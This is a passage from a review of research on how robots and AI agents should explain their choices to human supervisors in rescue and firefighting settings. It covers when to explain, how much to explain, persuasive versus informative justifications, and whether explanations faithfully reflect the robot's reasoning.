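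| Situation awareness | Comprehension | Comprehension | Comprehension, and projection to changed situations | Projection |
| What the robot must be able to compute | How each factor moves its score away from a baseline | What the foil is, and which difference decided against it | The smallest realistic change that leads to another choice | Its own next actions, or their effects on people and things |
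| Reading time | A few seconds for a few bars | Shortest, if the supervisor named the foil | Longer, because the reader has to imagine another situation | Short for one forecast, longer for a list covering every option |
| Typical misreading | A short bar means that the factor could not have changed the choice | The robot's choice beats every alternative | The stated condition holds in all situations | The robot chose as it did because of this outcome |

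Marfil and colleagues map the explanations a robot can give onto Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are seeing regularities, predicting the effects of one's actions, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Forecasting an outcome requires the second rung, and giving a counterfactual requires the third. They also place "Why this instead of that?" on the third rung, although a robot with a strict ranking can answer it without imagining anything.

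### When to explain

The triage professionals wanted explanations mainly when they disagreed with the agent. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues turned this idea into a rule in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*. In their game, a person digs for treasure in a maze while drones with unreliable sensors search from the air and recommend a route. When new readings change the recommendation, the drones must decide whether to justify the change.

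The rule measures two kinds of mismatch. D is the difference between the reward the drones expect from the new route and the reward the person expects from their own. T measures how far the two routes diverge:

T = Σ δ^d(s)

The sum runs over the squares s that lie on only one of the routes, d(s) is the distance from the person to the square, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives nearby squares more weight. The value of a justification is

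V = max(αD, βT, κD + λT)

and the drones give one only if V exceeds C, the cost of interrupting the person. The designers tune the weights and the cost for each task.

Suppose δ is 0.5. If each route has its own squares at distances 1 and 2, T = 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. If the routes diverge only at distances 4 and 5, T is about 0.19. A change of direction right in front of the person therefore counts eight times as much as the same change three squares further on.

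To test the rule, the researchers showed ten graduate students recordings of the game and asked how useful a justification would be at various moments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.34 for justifications on every turn, 2.74 for one every four turns and 4.16 for those timed by the rule. The last two schedules both had five justifications in 21 turns, so the difference between their ratings came from the timing. But the students only watched, and the study did not measure whether better timing improved anyone's decisions.

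The rule also depends on a guess about what the person expects. The drone system treats the last route a person received as the one they still expect. A team leader who has privately concluded that the robot should go to B would get no explanation if the robot had always recommended A. The rule also wouldn't prompt an explanation when the robot and the leader make the same mistake. Supervisors therefore also need a way to request an explanation.

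### Persuading people and informing them

In a second study, Luebbers and colleagues used this timing rule with four kinds of justification. Each compares the new route with the old one, so all four are closer to contrastive explanations, although the researchers call them counterfactual. Two give evidence from the map, either the probability of finding treasure at the two destinations or a heatmap of the whole maze. The other two forecast results, either how many moves each route will take to reach a treasure or how many treasures the person will find overall.

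The 91 participants, recruited online, played two rounds of 60 turns each.

| Measure | Forecasts of results | Evidence from the map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move at moments chosen by the rule | 1.70 | 2.93 | 1.85 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who read forecasts followed the advice significantly more often than either of the other groups and found more treasure. But they trusted the system less than people who saw evidence did, and had more trouble interpreting its justifications. A forecast that the new route needs fewer moves gives the reader little to check, whereas a map of probabilities takes longer to read but lets people form their own view.

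Following the advice helped because the drones performed their task well. The researchers warn that with poor advice, the same forecasts would probably have misled people. They recommend forecasts when the robot knows more than the person or time is very short, and evidence when the person is the better judge. But a supervisor deciding whether to override often does not know who is the better judge in that case, so it makes sense to include the robot's reason with any forecast.

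### How much to explain

Two Delft bachelor's theses tested changes to the firefighting robot's explanations. Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, used general statements about when the robot keeps a decision. Ibanez (2024), in *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, shortened the text and chart each time the same kind of decision came up. Later versions replaced a full paragraph about the deployment with a question, the score and the word "Contributions".

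Each thesis compared 20 people who saw the new explanations with 20 who saw the usual charts, and found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or overriding. In Ibanez's study, satisfaction was 3.82 out of 5 with the shrinking explanations and 3.89 with the constant ones. Comparisons between groups of 20 can easily miss a moderate difference, so this does not show that the two are equally good. Ibanez's control group has the same averages for capacity trust, satisfaction and overriding as the control group in Wu's thesis on changed inputs. The theses therefore probably shared a control group, which means their results are not fully independent.

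General statements should help people predict the robot in new situations, and shorter messages should save time, but neither thesis measured the outcome its explanations were best suited to improve. The participants were mostly students who played for 15 minutes, whereas the case for shortening explanations is strongest for people who have worked with a robot for months.

One of Pandeva's example messages shows how a general statement can mislead. The robot passes the supervisor the decision whether to rescue a victim who is far from the fire source while the temperature is too high. It adds that the score exceeds the threshold in 30.77% of such cases, which suggests that it usually makes these decisions itself. Pandeva calculated the percentage by trying all values of the remaining time from 0 to 150 minutes. In the published version of the simulation, however, the temperature becomes too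 high only when 50 minutes remain. Under the published formula, the score in such cases exceeds 4.1, the threshold in Ibanez's study, once fewer than 47.4 minutes remain. If Pandeva's version worked the same way, the robot would have passed nearly all these decisions to the supervisor.

### A real robot that proposes where to go

TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), the system behind Verhagen's robot for smoke-filled rooms, lets the operator control the amount of information. The robot chooses the three destinations it proposes by ranking the squares around it with 22 rules drawn from discussions with firefighters. The rules take into account travel time, clutter on the path and the distance to doors, victims and obstacles, which the operator marks on a map.

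The screen highlights the three best and three worst destinations, and a radar chart compares their values on each factor. The operator can hide the worst destinations, the scores or the chart's labels. The chart is mainly a contrastive explanation, but its foils are not well chosen, because an operator is more likely to wonder about a nearby door that just missed the top three than about the worst destinations.

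Four people tried both TEAMS and remote control for up to 15 minutes each, using a blurred camera image to simulate smoke. With TEAMS, the median number of crashes fell from 3 to 0.5, but the median share of rooms explored also fell, from 87.5% to 37.5%. The participants liked the proposals and the automatic driving, but two of them hardly used the radar chart. One suggested choosing what to display only once, before the start, which would spare the operator that decision during a fire.

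Another 26 people watched recordings of both systems. They preferred remote control and expected a higher workload with TEAMS (50 out of 100, against 39 for remote control). An expert who had operated firefighting robots preferred TEAMS but wanted to be able to take full manual control at times. He also pointed out that the best rules depend on the mission, since a team may want to map a building before attending to victims.

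### Whether the explanation is true of the robot

A well-timed explanation of suitable length is of little use if it does not faithfully report what produced the robot's choice. People may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. In the rescue study, the firefighter gave top marks for reasons and prediction to a combination of explanations that contained a false counterfactual.

A robot that follows a ranking or a formula can build its explanation from the same calculation that produced the choice. Nobody can directly observe a neural network's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, which depend on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

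One test, from *Walk the Talk?* (2025), compares the factors that most affect a language model's answers with the factors its explanations mention. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a rescue robot always goes to the first victim on a list, and the search team lists victims nearest first. "I chose A because A is nearest" would help a supervisor predict the robot's choices, so it would pass the second test even though the robot never uses distance. The first test could expose the error if someone changed the distances without reordering the list.

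The problem is most pressing when a language model writes the explanation, because it can produce a convincing reason without access to the real one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this for simulated search-and-rescue agents in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Their program watches an agent and builds a decision tree that imitates its behavior. It then gives the language model only the branch that applies to the current situation, which the model puts into words.

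In one test, an agent's move fitted either of two strategies, exploring rooms or clearing rubble. When the agent was exploring, explanations based on the tree identified the strategy in 90% of cases, while explanations written without it never did. People also predicted the agents' behavior better with the tree-based explanations, but they struggled to spot invented facts in other explanations. Because the tree only imitates the agent, it can produce the same move for a different reason, and the language model will then explain the tree instead of the agent. Much of the evaluation used agents with hand-written rules, which a tree can copy more easily than a learned policy.

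Some robots write a plan in words before they move. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Do What You Say* that the movements do not always match the plan. In their example, a robot arm plans to pick up a tin of soup but grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

The proposed remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate each one and have a second model choose the one whose result best fits the robot's written plan. This raised task success by 8% in familiar situations. For a supervisor, the plan is a forecast of the robot's behaviour, and checking movements against it makes the forecast more likely to come true. The method does not show why the robot chose that plan, and using it on a rescue robot would require a good simulation of a collapsing building.

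Experiments in which people judged language models' answers suggest that supervisors will not reliably catch bad explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

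*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar effect for a model's reasoning and for explanations written afterwards. Only giving people arguments both for and against an answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Nobody seems to have tried this with a rescue robot, but the message would be easy to write: "A is nearer, which is your first priority. B is more seriously hurt and will wait twenty minutes."
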